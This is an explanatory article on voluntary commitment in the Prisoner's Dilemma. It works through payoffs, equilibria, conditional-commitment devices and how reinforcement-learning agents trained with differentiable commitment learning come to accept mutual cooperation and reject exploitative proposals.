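# Commitment in the Prisoner's Dilemma: how learning agents accept cooperation, refuse exploitation and answer constant defection

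## Why do promises fail in the Prisoner's Dilemma?

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both cooperated than if both defected. The name comes from a story in which the police hold two suspects in separate cells and offer each a lighter sentence for testifying against the other. A suspect cooperates with the other by keeping quiet and defects by testifying. Social scientists use the game to model arms races, price wars and other situations where sensible individual choices lead to a result nobody wanted.

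A binding agreement would let the players escape mutual defection. In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, Zhu, Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues (2025) trained artificial agents that learned to make such agreements for themselves. Each agent learned to accept a plan under which both players cooperate, reject a plan under which it alone would cooperate, and defect when no plan was in force. The payoffs explain why this behaviour is sensible and why a promise is not enough to produce it.

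### One round of the game

Zhu and colleagues used the numbers below, which can be read as years in prison with a minus sign in front. The first number in each cell goes to the player choosing the row, and the second to the partner choosing the column.

| | Partner cooperates (C) | Partner defects (D) |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates (C)** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Player defects (D)** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

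If the partner cooperates, the player gets −1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting. If the partner defects, the player gets −3 for cooperating and −2 for defecting. Defecting earns the player one point more whatever the partner does, so game theorists call it the dominant action. The payoffs are symmetric, so the same is true for the partner, and both players defect and get −2.

Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of strategies at which neither player can raise its own payoff by changing strategy alone. From mutual cooperation, either player gains a point by switching to defection. When one player cooperates and the other defects, the cooperator gains a point by switching, from −3 to −2. At mutual defection, a player who switched alone would drop from −2 to −3.

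Yet both players prefer −1 to −2, so moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation would be a Pareto improvement, a change that leaves at least one player better off and nobody worse off. An outcome that allows no Pareto improvement is Pareto-optimal. Mutual cooperation is Pareto-optimal, but so are the two outcomes where only one player defects, because any move away from them would leave the defector with less than 0. Pareto-optimality is therefore a weak standard that ignores fairness, and mutual defection is the only outcome in the table that doesn't meet it.

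One more number matters for everything that follows: the payoff a player can guarantee itself. A player who defects gets at least −2, whatever happens. The partner can also hold the player down to −2 by defecting. In symbols, the guaranteed payoff is the minimum, over the partner's actions, of the best the player can do in reply:

min { max(−1, 0), max(−3, −2) } = min { 0, −2 } = −2

A player can get −2 without anyone else's consent, so it has no reason to agree to less. Game theorists call a payoff individually rational if it is at least this high.

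### Talk, and tying one's own hands

Suppose the suspects can telephone each other before they decide, and each promises to keep quiet. Nothing enforces these promises or penalises breaking them, so economists call them cheap talk. The call doesn't change the payoffs. A player who believes the partner's promise expects −1 from keeping quiet and 0 from defecting, while one who doesn't believe it expects −3 and −2. A self-interested player therefore defects whether or not it trusts its partner.

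This is why more or better communication doesn't help. Zhu and colleagues, following earlier work on the causes of war, distinguish two reasons cooperation can fail. In an information problem, the players lack some fact that they can learn by talking, though they may also lie. In a commitment problem, they may know everything relevant and still be unable to make a credible promise. The Prisoner's Dilemma is purely a commitment problem, since both players know the whole payoff table from the start.

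The players lack a commitment device, which is something that makes an agreed action binding. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in the 1950s that a player can gain by binding itself in advance, for instance by handing its move to an agent with an irreversible instruction. So perhaps one suspect should bind itself to cooperate and hope that the other cooperates too.

*Commitment games* (Renou, 2009) generalizes this idea using games with two stages. Players first commit to some of their available strategies, giving up the others, and then play the game that remains. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can give up D, give up C, or keep both. Anyone who still has D in the second stage will use it, because D is dominant, so the only choice that matters is whether to give up D. If both players give it up, each gets −1. If only one does, that player gets −3 and the other gets 0. If neither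 does, each gets −2. These are the payoffs in the original table, so the commitment stage is itself a Prisoner's Dilemma, with "give up D" in place of "cooperate", and both players keep D.

Promises fail in the Prisoner's Dilemma because of the partner's incentives, and in other games one-sided commitment works well. *Commitment games revisited* (Ishii, 2022) gives a small example with actions a and b. If both players choose a, each gets 2, and if both choose b, each gets 1. If the first player chooses b and the second chooses a, the first gets 3 and the second gets 0. If the first chooses a and the second chooses b, both get 0. The first player earns more from b whatever the second player does, so without commitment both choose b and get 1 each. But the second player does best by matching the first player's action, so if the first player gives up b in advance, both choose a and get 2. In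 the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best reply to a partner who can only cooperate is to defect, so a player who commits to C gives the other a reason to exploit them.

Renou shows, however, that the power to commit can lead to efficient outcomes in the Prisoner's Dilemma when the players repeat it a fixed number of times, but not when they play a single round.

### Promises that depend on promises

The obvious fix is to make the promise conditional: "I bind myself to cooperate, provided that you bind yourself too." This commitment takes effect only if the other player also makes a binding promise. Ordinary contracts work the same way, in that neither party is bound until both have signed.

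Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, illustrate the idea with a divorcing couple whose settlement has the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each spouse may hire a lawyer. Tough lawyers defect against everyone. Flexible lawyers cooperate if they face another flexible lawyer and defect against all others, and lawyers know each other's type. Either spouse may also do without a lawyer and simply cooperate or defect. Putting the payoffs from above into their example gives the following results for the spouse choosing the row:

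| Own choice | Other hires flexible | Other hires tough | Other unrepresented, cooperates | Other unrepresented, defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flexible lawyer** | −1 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| **Tough lawyer** | −2 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| **No lawyer, cooperate** | −3 | −3 | −1 | −3 |
| **No lawyer, defect** | −2 | −2 | 0 | −2 |

In every column, the flexible lawyer does at least as well as any alternative, and in the first column it does strictly better. Hiring one is therefore safe whatever the other spouse does, and if both spouses hire one, neither gains by changing. This makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium of a game played once. If one spouse drops the flexible lawyer, the other side switches from cooperation to defection, which removes the gain that made defection tempting.

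In the table, if both spouses hire tough lawyers, neither gains by switching alone. Mutual defection is therefore still an equilibrium, and the device makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. The flexible lawyer defects against a spouse who cooperates without a lawyer, because that spouse has made no binding promise.

The theorem in the paper's title generalises the example. For any two-player game with finitely many actions, Kalai and colleagues construct a single set of commitment devices whose equilibria cover every individually rational payoff that the players could reach by jointly randomising over outcomes. The devices are voluntary, so each player can always decline and play the original game. (The name "folk theorem" comes from a well-known result about repeated games, which yields the same set of payoffs.) In the Prisoner's Dilemma, these payoffs include −1 each from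 mutual cooperation and −1.5 each from a coin toss over who defects on whom. They also include an average of −2 for one player and −0.5 for the other, from a plan in which both cooperate half the time and only the first player cooperates the other half. A plan in which one player always cooperates and the other always defects is excluded, because −3 is below the −2 that a player can guarantee by defecting. Conditional commitment therefore protects a player from anything worse than −2, but the theorem doesn't single out the fair deal, and Kalai and colleagues note that so many equilibria leave the players with a lot of coordinating to do.

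In the proof's construction, each player submits a joint plan, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If the two plans match, the device adds the two numbers and uses the fractional part of the sum to draw an outcome from the plan, so neither player can bias the draw. If the plans differ, or if either player opts out, both play their fallback actions, which are D in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

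Conditional promises can be circular. If both players commit to matching the other's action, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both fit the promises, and nothing determines which one happens. If one commits to match and the other to mismatch, no outcome fits both promises. Kalai and colleagues give a commercial example in which two shops each advertise that they will undercut any competitor by $50. Spelling out the conditions in full leads to a regress, because my promise depends on yours, which depends on mine. In 1971 Nigel Howard dealt with this by building an infinite hierarchy of rules, where the rules at each level respond to those at the level below. Kalai and colleagues tentatively attribute the model's limited use since then to its complexity.

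Their solution is to make each device respond to the other player's choice of device, never to the action that device produces. A flexible lawyer responds to the type of lawyer on the other side, which is settled before anybody acts. This removes the contradictions, but somebody has to specify in advance how each device responds to every opposing device, and each player has to be able to inspect the other's device. Zhu and colleagues object that this may be impractical, since it requires players to reveal their commitment strategies or, where the players are programs that read each other, their source code. They also describe the space of conditional commitments as recursive and potentially infinite. Four options are enough in the lawyer example, but such a space is a real obstacle for a learning agent that has to find a good commitment by trial and error in an unfamiliar game.

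### Proposing, voting and acting

The alternative that Zhu and colleagues put forward is the Markov commitment game. Each step of it has three stages.

1. Each player announces an action that it proposes to take. The two announcements together form the joint proposal, written (own action, partner's action). What one player sees as (C, D), the other sees as (D, C).
2. Both players see the joint proposal, and each votes yes or no on it.
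3. If both voted yes, the game carries out the proposed actions. If either voted no, both players choose freely, as in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma.

The game environment itself is the commitment device, because neither player can go back on the plan once both have voted yes. In some other settings, players can break a commitment but face a penalty. "Markov" refers to a standard assumption about games with many steps, that what happens next depends only on the current state and the actions taken, not on the earlier history. Proposals and votes affect the payoffs only through the actions they lead to.

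A policy is an agent's rule for choosing, usually with probabilities attached. An agent in this game has one for each stage:

- The proposal policy takes the current state and gives the probability of proposing each action.
- The commitment policy takes the state and the joint proposal and gives the probability of voting yes.
- The action policy takes the state and gives the probability of each action when there is no joint commitment.

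A single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma has only one state, so an agent's strategy consists of six probabilities: one for proposing C, four for voting yes (one for each possible joint proposal), and one for cooperating when no plan is in force. The action policy doesn't take the proposals as an input, so an agent whose partner has just proposed D acts in the third stage as it would after any other failed proposal.

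Each agent tries only to maximize its own return, which is the sum of its rewards over time, with later rewards counting for less. The return is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. In a one-round game, the return is the payoff in the table. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm trains an agent by trial and error, repeatedly adjusting the agent's policies toward choices that have brought higher returns.

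The vote removes the regress. A yes means "I will do my part if you also vote yes". This is a conditional commitment, but the condition is part of the game's rules, so neither player has to write it into a promise. Each player votes on a pair of definite actions that has already been proposed, such as (C, C), and neither vote takes the other as an input. Four possible joint proposals and four possible pairs of votes make sixteen cases. In the four cases with two yes votes, the game carries out the plan. In the other twelve, the players are free to choose their own actions. A clash like the one between "match" and "mismatch" cannot arise, and neither player needs to inspect the other's strategy. For plans with several steps, the size of a commitment grows only in proportion to the number of steps.

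Markov commitment games also ease the coordination problem with contracts. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this problem with an estate agent's office that has a stack of possible contracts, where a sale goes through only if buyer and seller sign the same one. In a Markov commitment game, each player proposes only its own action, and the two proposals together form a single plan to vote on. The design covers less than the theorem does, because proposals must be definite actions and so the players can't vote on randomised plans. Zhu and colleagues leave such plans to future work.

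A player who wants to cooperate is safer here than under one-sided commitment, where binding itself to C meant getting −3 if its partner defected. If it proposes C and sees its partner propose D, it can vote no, and its offer lapses. Both players then choose freely, and the player who voted no can guarantee itself at least −2 by defecting.

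## Which proposals should a self-interested player accept?

The right vote depends on what will happen if the plan fails, and the right proposal depends on how both players will vote on it. The game is therefore easiest to solve by starting with the final stage and working back to the proposals, a method called backward induction.

### Working backwards

When no plan is in force, the players face the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, so both defect and get −2. This is the disagreement payoff, and a self-interested player should compare every joint proposal with it.

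| Joint proposal (own action, partner's action) | Payoff if the plan goes ahead | Payoff if it fails | Best vote | Partner's best vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **(C, C)** | −1 | −2 | Yes | Yes |
| **(D, C)** | 0 | −2 | Yes | No |
| **(C, D)** | −3 | −2 | No | Yes |
| **(D, D)** | −2 | −2 | Either | Either |

If both players vote this way, an exploitative proposal always fails because the player who would get −3 rejects it. If (D, D) passes, the players get only what they would have got anyway. Mutual cooperation is the only proposal that can pass and change their payoffs.

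A player's vote matters only if the partner votes yes. Suppose the partner does so with probability q. Voting no gives the player −2 on any proposal. Voting yes gives the following averages:

- −2 + q on (C, C)
- −2 + 2q on (D, C)
- −2 − q on (C, D)

The votes in the table are strictly better than the alternatives if q is above zero and no worse if q is zero, so the player doesn't have to estimate how likely its partner is to agree.

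The player does need to know what its partner will do if the plan fails. Suppose the partner would cooperate with probability x. The player would then average −2 + 2x by defecting. If x were above one half, this would be more than the −1 from (C, C), so the player should reject mutual cooperation. It should still reject (C, D), and for any x above zero it should reject (D, D) too. But a self-interested partner has no reason to cooperate without a plan, so x is zero and the table still applies.

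With the votes settled, each pair of proposals leads to a definite result:

| | Partner proposes C | Partner proposes D |
|---|---|---|
| **Player proposes C** | −1, −1 | −2, −2 |
| **Player proposes D** | −2, −2 | −2, −2 |

Proposing C gives a player −1 if the partner also proposes C, and −2 otherwise. Proposing D always gives −2. So proposing C is never worse than proposing D, and it is better if the partner proposes C. This assumes that the partner votes sensibly. Against a partner who proposed C and accepted everything, proposing D would earn 0.

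Zhu and colleagues summarized the strategy in a talk on their paper. The player proposes cooperation, commits if its partner has also proposed it, and otherwise rejects the plan. If there is no agreement, the player defects.

### The proof that cooperation is stable

Proposition 4.1 in the paper by Zhu and colleagues states that mutual cooperation is a "Pareto-dominant" Nash equilibrium of the Markov commitment game built on the Prisoner's Dilemma. The proof gives both players the strategy above, except that either vote on (D, D) will do. Both propose C, both vote yes, and each gets −1. The proof then asks whether one player could do better by switching to another deterministic strategy, meaning one without any randomness, while its partner stays put. The possible switches are these:

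1. **The player proposes D.** The partner sees itself cooperating with a defector and votes no. The plan fails however the player votes, and the partner defects. The player gets −2 if it defects and −3 if it cooperates.
2. **The player proposes C but votes no on (C, C).** The plan fails and the partner defects, so the player again gets −2 or −3.
3. **The player proposes C and votes yes on (C, C), but changes something else.** It might change its votes on other proposals, or its action when there is no plan. Neither comes into play, because (C, C) is the joint proposal and it passes. The player still gets −1.

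No switch gives a payoff above −1. Randomising can't help either, because a random mix of strategies gives an average of their payoffs.

This works because the partner is willing to refuse exploitative proposals and to defect after a failed plan. If the partner accepted exploitative proposals, the player could propose D and get 0. If the partner cooperated after a failed plan, the player could vote no on (C, C), defect, and get 0. So the behaviour that protects a player from exploitation also removes its partner's temptation to abandon the agreement. Voting yes on (D, C) has no such role. Neither player proposes D in this equilibrium, so a player who would refuse to exploit its partner could take part equally well.

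Zhu and colleagues give "Pareto-dominant" the usual definition of "Pareto-optimal", which the exploitative outcomes also meet. Game theorists usually call an equilibrium Pareto-dominant only if it is better for the players than every other equilibrium, and the proof does not include that comparison.

The stronger claim still holds in the one-round game. An exploitative plan can't go ahead in equilibrium, because the player getting −3 could vote no, defect and get at least −2. Without a plan, neither player will cooperate, because defecting gives a higher payoff. So every equilibrium leads to mutual cooperation, mutual defection, or a random mixture of the two, and neither player can get more than −1.

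The proof shows that voluntary commitment makes mutual cooperation stable in a game where it otherwise wouldn't be. It doesn't show that cooperation is the only stable result or that players will reach it.

### Mutual defection is stable too

If both players vote no on everything and then defect, both get −2. Neither can improve on that alone, because switching to yes changes nothing when the partner's no is enough to stop the plan. Players can also get stuck at the proposal stage. If both propose D, a player who switches to C creates a plan in which it is exploited, and the best it can do is reject the plan and get −2 again. This can happen even if both players would accept (C, C), because neither can bring it about alone.

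Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that mutual defection remains an equilibrium and add a training constraint that steers agents toward mutually beneficial proposals.

The approval mechanism, a closely related game, shows how common the bad equilibria are. Each player chooses C or D, sees the other's choice, and then approves or rejects it. If both approve, the choices stand. If either rejects, both get the payoff from mutual defection. This is the Markov commitment game with the outcome of the last stage fixed. Zhu and colleagues let the players choose freely after a failed vote, which would lead to mutual defection, while the approval mechanism imposes that result.

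*The Approval Mechanism Experiment* (Saijo, Okano and Yamakawa, 2016) counts the equilibria of this game. A deterministic strategy specifies one choice and a vote in each of four possible situations, so each player has 32 strategies and there are 1,024 pairs. Of these, 416 are Nash equilibria. Only 16 lead to mutual cooperation, and the other 400 give both players the mutual-defection payoff. The paper uses different payoffs from those here: 14 each for mutual cooperation, 10 each for mutual defection, and 17 for a lone defector while the cooperator gets 7. The count still applies because it depends only on how the payoffs rank the outcomes, and that ranking is the same.

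The Markov commitment game also has 416 such equilibria, although the extra choice of action raises the number of strategy pairs to 4,096. The number of equilibria stays the same because none can include a player who would cooperate without a plan. That player's partner could always get 0 by voting no and defecting, so it would accept nothing less. But the partner can get 0 only if the player gets −3, which the player could avoid by defecting.

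These counts aren't probabilities. Many of the equilibria differ only in how the players would vote on proposals that never come up. The counts still show that the Nash condition alone is a poor guide to what the players will do.

A common way to narrow the possibilities is to keep only subgame-perfect equilibria, where the players' strategies must be in equilibrium from every point in the game onward, including points they never reach. Saijo and colleagues found that 96 of the 416 pass this test, but only 16 of those lead to cooperation. The test doesn't rule out two players who both vote no on (C, C), because neither can change the result alone.

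### Removing weakly dominated choices

A player who votes no on (C, C) gains nothing if the partner also votes no, and loses a point if the partner votes yes. Voting no is therefore weakly dominated, meaning that it never does better than voting yes and sometimes does worse. Saijo, Masuda and Yamakawa (2018), in *Approval Mechanism to Solve Prisoner's Dilemma*, removed weakly dominated choices stage by stage, starting from the end of the game, and showed that only mutual cooperation remains.

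Zhu and colleagues don't make this argument for their own game, but it carries over once the free choice of actions is added as the last stage:

1. **Actions without a plan.** Cooperating always pays one point less than defecting, so it goes. Every failed plan now gives −2.
2. **Votes.** On (C, C), voting yes gives −1 or −2, depending on the partner's vote, while voting no gives −2 in both cases, so no goes. On (D, C), yes gives 0 or −2 and no gives −2, so no goes again. On (C, D), yes gives −3 or −2 and no gives −2, so yes goes. On (D, D), everything gives −2 and both votes stay.
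3. **Proposals.** Proposing C gives −1 or −2 and proposing D gives −2, so D goes.

The elimination leaves only the strategy from the proof of Proposition 4.1, including the free vote on (D, D). It therefore gives a reason to expect cooperation, whereas the proposition shows only that cooperation is possible. In experiments on the approval mechanism, Saijo and colleagues found that this kind of elimination predicted people's behaviour better than subgame perfection did.

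The result of removing weakly dominated choices can depend on the order of removal. Within each stage the order makes no difference, as Saijo and colleagues noted in the 2016 paper, but dominated votes must be removed before dominated proposals. At the outset, proposing D isn't weakly dominated, because it earns 0 against a partner who proposes C and accepts everything. It becomes a bad choice only once the player can rule out a partner who accepts everything. The argument therefore requires both players to be self-interested and each to expect the other to vote sensibly.

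It also requires a game with only two actions. Saijo and colleagues report that, with more than two, the approval mechanism no longer guarantees the efficient outcome under this kind of elimination. The payoffs used here can show why. They are equivalent to a game in which both players start at −2, and cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 point and raises its partner's by 2. A third option, cooperating three-quarters of the way, would lower the player's payoff by 0.75 and raise its partner's by 1.5.

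Suppose one player proposes full cooperation and the other proposes three-quarters. The plan would give −1.5 to the full cooperator and −0.75 to the player holding back. The full cooperator is getting the worse end of the deal, but −1.5 is still better than −2, so it should vote yes. Working back to the proposals gives these payoffs for the player choosing the row:

| | Partner proposes full cooperation | Partner proposes three-quarters | Partner proposes D |
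|---|---|---|---|
| **Full cooperation** | −1 | −1.5 | −2 |
| **Three-quarters** | −0.75 | −1.25 | −2 |
| **Defection** | −2 | −2 | −2 |

Proposing three-quarters now weakly dominates both alternatives. The players get −1.25 each, although they could have had −1. The vote stops a player from falling below its disagreement payoff, but it gives the player no reason to refuse a somewhat unfair deal that is still better than disagreement. This problem doesn't arise when the only choices are C and D, because any attempt to take more than −1 leaves the partner with −3.

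### Why both players have to agree

If a player votes yes in the Markov commitment game, either the plan goes ahead exactly as the player saw it, or it fails and the player can still defect for at least −2. Accepting a plan worth −2 or more is therefore safe, even if the player knows nothing about how its partner will vote.

Suppose instead that a single yes vote were enough to bind both players. A player who proposed D to a partner proposing C could vote yes on its own plan and get 0, and the partner's no vote wouldn't prevent it. The proof of Proposition 4.1 would fail in the case where a player switches to proposing D, since that switch would earn 0 instead of −2. The proposal stage would then have the same payoffs as the original Prisoner's Dilemma, so both players would propose D.

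The rule could also make each yes vote bind only the player who cast it. Voting yes on (C, C) would then be a one-sided commitment to cooperate, and both players would vote no for the same reason neither gives up D in Renou's game. The proof would fail in the case where a player votes no on (C, C), because the partner's yes vote would still commit the partner to cooperating, and the player could defect and get 0.

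## How do agents learn when to commit?

Players who know the payoff table and can count on each other to vote sensibly can find the right votes by backward induction. A learning agent starts with neither advantage and with three policies that are close to random, so it has to learn what each choice is worth by playing. Zhu and colleagues train such agents with differentiable commitment learning (DCL), which adjusts all three policies in small steps toward higher returns. DCL is "differentiable" because the calculation that improves an agent's proposals passes through the partner's commitment policy, and so accounts for how a different proposal would change the partner's vote.

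### One cycle of training

DCL repeats this cycle thousands of times:

1. The agents play a batch of games with their current policies, drawing proposals, then votes, then actions, and recording the payoffs.
2. Each agent fits a value network, which predicts its return from the current state and the actions of both players. The fitting reduces the average squared gap between the predictions and the returns that the agent received.
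3. Each agent uses these predictions to estimate a gradient for each policy. The gradient measures how the agent's expected return would respond to a small change in each of the policy's parameters.
4. Each agent moves its parameters a short way in the direction that raises its return.

In the one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, the value network has only four numbers to learn, the agent's own payoffs in the table. It doesn't need proposals or votes as inputs, because mutual cooperation is worth −1 whether the players reached it through a binding plan or by free choice. The same network can therefore estimate the value of both a proposal and the alternative to it.

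An agent that treated its partner as part of the environment would have a harder job, because the value of its own cooperation would change as the partner learned. That value is −1 if the partner always cooperates and −3 if the partner always defects. The value of a joint action is fixed in a one-round game, but in longer games it still depends on what both players do afterwards.

### The three gradients

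Lemma 5.1 in the paper gives a gradient for each policy. With two players, the following shorthand makes the formulas easier to read:

- Q(m) is the agent's predicted return if the players carry out the joint proposal m.
- Q(a) is its predicted return from a, the pair of actions that the two action policies choose.
- c is the agent's vote and c′ the partner's, with 1 for yes and 0 for no.
- R is Q(m) if both vote yes and Q(a) otherwise.
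- φ, ψ and π are the agent's proposal, commitment and action policies, and ψ′ is the partner's commitment policy.

Up to a constant factor, each gradient is the average of one of these expressions over many games:

- Action policy: (1 − cc′) · Q(a) · ∇log π(own action)
- Commitment policy: R · ∇log ψ(c) + [Q(m) − Q(a)] · c′ · ∇c
- Proposal policy: R · [∇log φ(own proposal) + ∇log ψ(c) + ∇log ψ′(c′)] + [Q(m) − Q(a)] · [c′ · ∇c + c · ∇c′]

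The symbol ∇ is the slope with respect to the parameters of the policy that the agent is updating. A term such as ∇log π(own action), called a score function, gives the direction in which to change those parameters to make the chosen action more likely. Multiplying it by the return and averaging over many games favours the choices that did better. All the payoffs here are zero or negative, so a single update usually makes the chosen action less likely, but the reduction is largest for the worst choices.

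The action policy's gradient contains the factor 1 − cc′, which is zero whenever a plan passes because the free actions then have no effect. The action policy therefore learns only from failed plans. Defection is the dominant action when a plan fails, so the gradient always pushes the policy towards it, by an amount that depends on how often plans fail. Agents that agreed to everything from the first game would never learn to defect after a disagreement, although the prospect of that defection makes mutual cooperation stable.

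The commitment policy's first term makes a vote more likely if good returns tend to follow it. Its second term, which counts only if the partner voted yes, compares the plan directly with free play.

The proposal policy has the most terms because a proposal affects the payoff by several routes. Suppose the partner has proposed C and the agent switches its own proposal from D to C. The partner now sees mutual cooperation instead of a plan to exploit it, so it is more likely to vote yes. The plan then passes more often, and each time it does, the agent gets −1 instead of the disagreement payoff. The terms ∇log ψ′(c′) and ∇c′ account for this effect of the proposal on the agent's own return through the partner's vote. In their talk, Zhu and colleagues call it the indirect effect, and they call the effect of an agent's policies on its own return the direct effect.

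### Taking the slope of a vote

The terms ∇c and ∇c′ pose a technical problem because a yes-or-no vote has no useful slope. When a parameter changes slightly, the vote usually stays the same and occasionally flips. Zhu and colleagues therefore use Gumbel-Softmax sampling, which replaces the vote with a number between 0 and 1.

Let p be the probability of voting yes, and let ℓ = log(p / (1 − p)). A computer can draw an ordinary vote by picking a random number U between 0 and 1, computing L = log(U / (1 − U)), and voting yes if ℓ + L is above zero. This gives a yes with probability p. The relaxed vote uses the same random number in a smooth formula:

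relaxed vote = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ℓ + L)/τ))

The temperature τ controls how soft the vote is. If p is 0.5 and U is 0.7, the ordinary vote is yes and the relaxed vote at temperature 1 is 0.70. If p rises to 0.6 with the same U, the ordinary vote is still yes, but the relaxed vote rises to 0.78, and that change provides the slope. Relaxed votes move toward one half at high temperatures and toward 0 or 1 at low ones. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, Zhu and colleagues lower the temperature from 10 to 1 during training. They relax proposals in the same way, so slopes can pass from a proposal into the partner's commitment policy.

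That step also requires access to the partner's policy, so centralized DCL gives each agent its partner's actual policies and value network during training. Zhu and colleagues object to a similar disclosure in earlier commitment schemes. In centralized DCL, however, the disclosure ends with training, and a trained agent bases its vote only on the state and the joint proposal.

In decentralized DCL, each agent builds its own model of the partner. It fits the partner's value network to the partner's returns, then improves the modelled policies using the same three gradients, computed from the partner's point of view. The agent therefore still has to see the partner's payoffs, and it models the partner as another DCL learner. Zhu and colleagues note that these estimates introduce bias, mostly early in training, and that the bias shrinks as the modelled policies approach the real ones.

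### The exact gradient for each vote

This game is small enough that the exact gradient is easy to calculate without sampling. Suppose the agent votes yes with probability p and its partner votes yes with probability q, and both defect after a disagreement. The plan then passes with probability pq.

| Joint proposal (own action, partner's action) | Agent's expected payoff | Slope with respect to p |
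|---|---|---|
| **(C, C)** | −2 + pq | q |
| **(C, D)** | −2 − pq | −q |
| **(D, C)** | −2 + 2pq | 2q |
| **(D, D)** | −2 | 0 |

The signs agree with the best votes from backward induction, and the agent has no reason to learn anything about (D, D).

But every slope contains q. If the partner never accepts a proposal, the agent's vote on it never affects the outcome, so the agent gets no signal about how to vote. Two agents that both reject (C, C) every time will keep rejecting it however long they train. In learning, this corresponds to the equilibrium in which both players vote no on everything.

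The learning signal also weakens when the probability p is close to 0 or 1. The network stores p as the score ℓ, and p changes with ℓ at the rate p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. The exact gradient for ℓ is therefore the slope in the table multiplied by p(1 − p) and by the share of games in which that joint proposal comes up.

### The first games

Early in training, agents don't yet consistently defect after a disagreement. If both choose at random, the four outcomes are equally likely and the average payoff is (−1 − 3 + 0 − 2) / 4 = −1.5. The agents therefore compare early proposals with −1.5 rather than with the −2 they would each get from mutual defection.

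| Joint proposal | Expected payoff at the start | Slope with respect to p |
|---|---|---|
| **(C, C)** | −1.5 + 0.5pq | 0.5q |
| **(C, D)** | −1.5 − 1.5pq | −1.5q |
| **(D, C)** | −1.5 + 1.5pq | 1.5q |
| **(D, D)** | −1.5 − 0.5pq | −0.5q |

Early in training, the signal in favour of mutual cooperation is half as strong as it will be later, because random play already produces some cooperation. The signal against being exploited is 1.5 times as strong as it will be later. The agents also have a temporary reason to reject (D, D), which disappears once they have learned to defect when there is no plan. Any tendency to reject that they acquire in the meantime can persist.

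The exact gradient initially pushes both agents toward proposing D, away from cooperation. When all votes are random, both players vote yes in a quarter of games, whatever the proposal. Proposing D is then like playing D in a Prisoner's Dilemma that counts one time in four, and it earns the agent 0.25 more than proposing C.

The incentive reverses in favor of proposing C once the partner learns to accept mutual cooperation and reject exploitation. Suppose the partner proposes C, the agent would accept either plan, and both defect after a disagreement. If the partner accepts mutual cooperation with probability a and being exploited with probability b, the agent's expected payoff is −2 + a from proposing C and −2 + 2b from proposing D. Proposing C is better only if a is more than twice b. At the start, when disagreement is worth −1.5, a has to be more than three times b.

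So the agents need to learn to refuse exploitation before their proposals settle on D. If each proposes C only 5% of the time, (C, C) comes up in one game in 400, and the agents have little chance to learn to accept it.

### Rare proposals and early exploration

Some proposals also become rare as agents learn to cooperate. Once both agents nearly always propose C, they seldom vote on anything except (C, C). At the start, (C, D) comes up in a quarter of games, and the exact gradient for the agent's vote on it is 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.25 × −1.5, or about −0.047. Suppose that both agents later propose C 99% of the time, that the agent accepts (C, D) with probability 0.1, and that the partner accepts it with probability 0.9. If both now defect after a disagreement, the gradient is 0.0099 × 0.9 × 0.09 × −1, or about −0.0008, which is nearly sixty times weaker.

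The would-be exploiter also loses its incentive to vote yes as the victim learns to vote no. We can calculate this effect exactly for two players who follow the gradients above at the same learning rate, with separate scores for each vote and (C, D) proposed at a steady rate. Both start by accepting (C, D) half the time. When the victim's acceptance rate has fallen to 10%, the exploiter's has risen to about 85%. Going from 10% to 1% takes the victim roughly six times as much training as reaching 10% did, and in that time the exploiter's rate rises only to about 91%. In real training, (C, D) also becomes a rarer proposal, so both votes would change even less.

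When a proposal becomes rare, an agent's reply to it depends heavily on what the agent learned while the proposal was still common. DCL trains only on new games played with the current policies, so an agent doesn't revisit early games to refresh a reply it rarely needs. Zhu and colleagues list this as a limitation because it requires more games than methods that reuse past experience. A single network handles all four joint proposals, so training on (C, C) can still change the replies to the other three, but those changes may be unrelated to what the other proposals are worth.

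Zhu and colleagues keep the agents exploring at first by adding an entropy bonus, an extra reward for choosing unpredictably. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the bonus's weight starts at 1 and falls to 0. If it falls by the listed decay of 0.0005 at each iteration, it reaches 0 after 2,000 of the 10,000 iterations.

### Steering the proposals

The second aid is the incentive-compatibility constraint. It requires that, for each player, the average value of the joint proposals should be at least as high as the average value of free play:

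average of Q(m) ≥ average of Q(a), for every player

DCL adds up the amounts by which both players' proposals fall short, multiplies the total by a weight λ, and trains each proposal policy to reduce the result while also raising the agent's own return. In their talk, Zhu and colleagues give λ as 0 for plain DCL and 1 for the constrained version, DCL-IC. The constraint applies only to proposals, so agents can still vote no.

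The paper doesn't work out this constraint's effect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but the payoffs determine it. If both agents propose C with probability x and freely cooperate with probability f, an average proposal is worth −2 + x to each of them and free play is worth −2 + f. The constraint then requires x to be at least f, so the agents' proposals must be at least as cooperative as their free actions. If x drops below f, raising an agent's own probability of proposing C lowers its payoff from proposals by 1 per unit and raises its partner's by 2, so the total shortfall falls by 1 per unit. With λ at 1, this effect is four times the initial pull of 0.25 toward proposing D.

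However, f falls toward zero as the agents learn to defect without a plan. At that point the constraint allows both of them to propose D every time. Zhu and colleagues point out that agents can always satisfy the constraint by proposing whatever they would do anyway, which is what two agents stuck in mutual defection do. The constraint can keep agents from settling into mutual defection early on, but it can't get them out once they have.

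The training algorithm in the paper differs slightly from the constraint as stated, because it computes the shortfall separately for each game instead of comparing averages. In a single game, a proposal can fall short of the free actions drawn in that game even if it does well on average. This changes the push on the proposals:

- If free play is random, the two players' shortfalls add up to 0.5 on average for (C, C) and to 1.5 for every other proposal. The penalty therefore pushes an agent toward proposing C, with a strength equal to the probability that its partner proposes C. At the start that strength is 0.5, twice the opposing pull.
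- If both players defect in free play, the total is 1 for an exploitative proposal and 0 for (C, C) or (D, D). The penalty then pushes an agent toward C if its partner proposes C more than half the time, and toward D otherwise.

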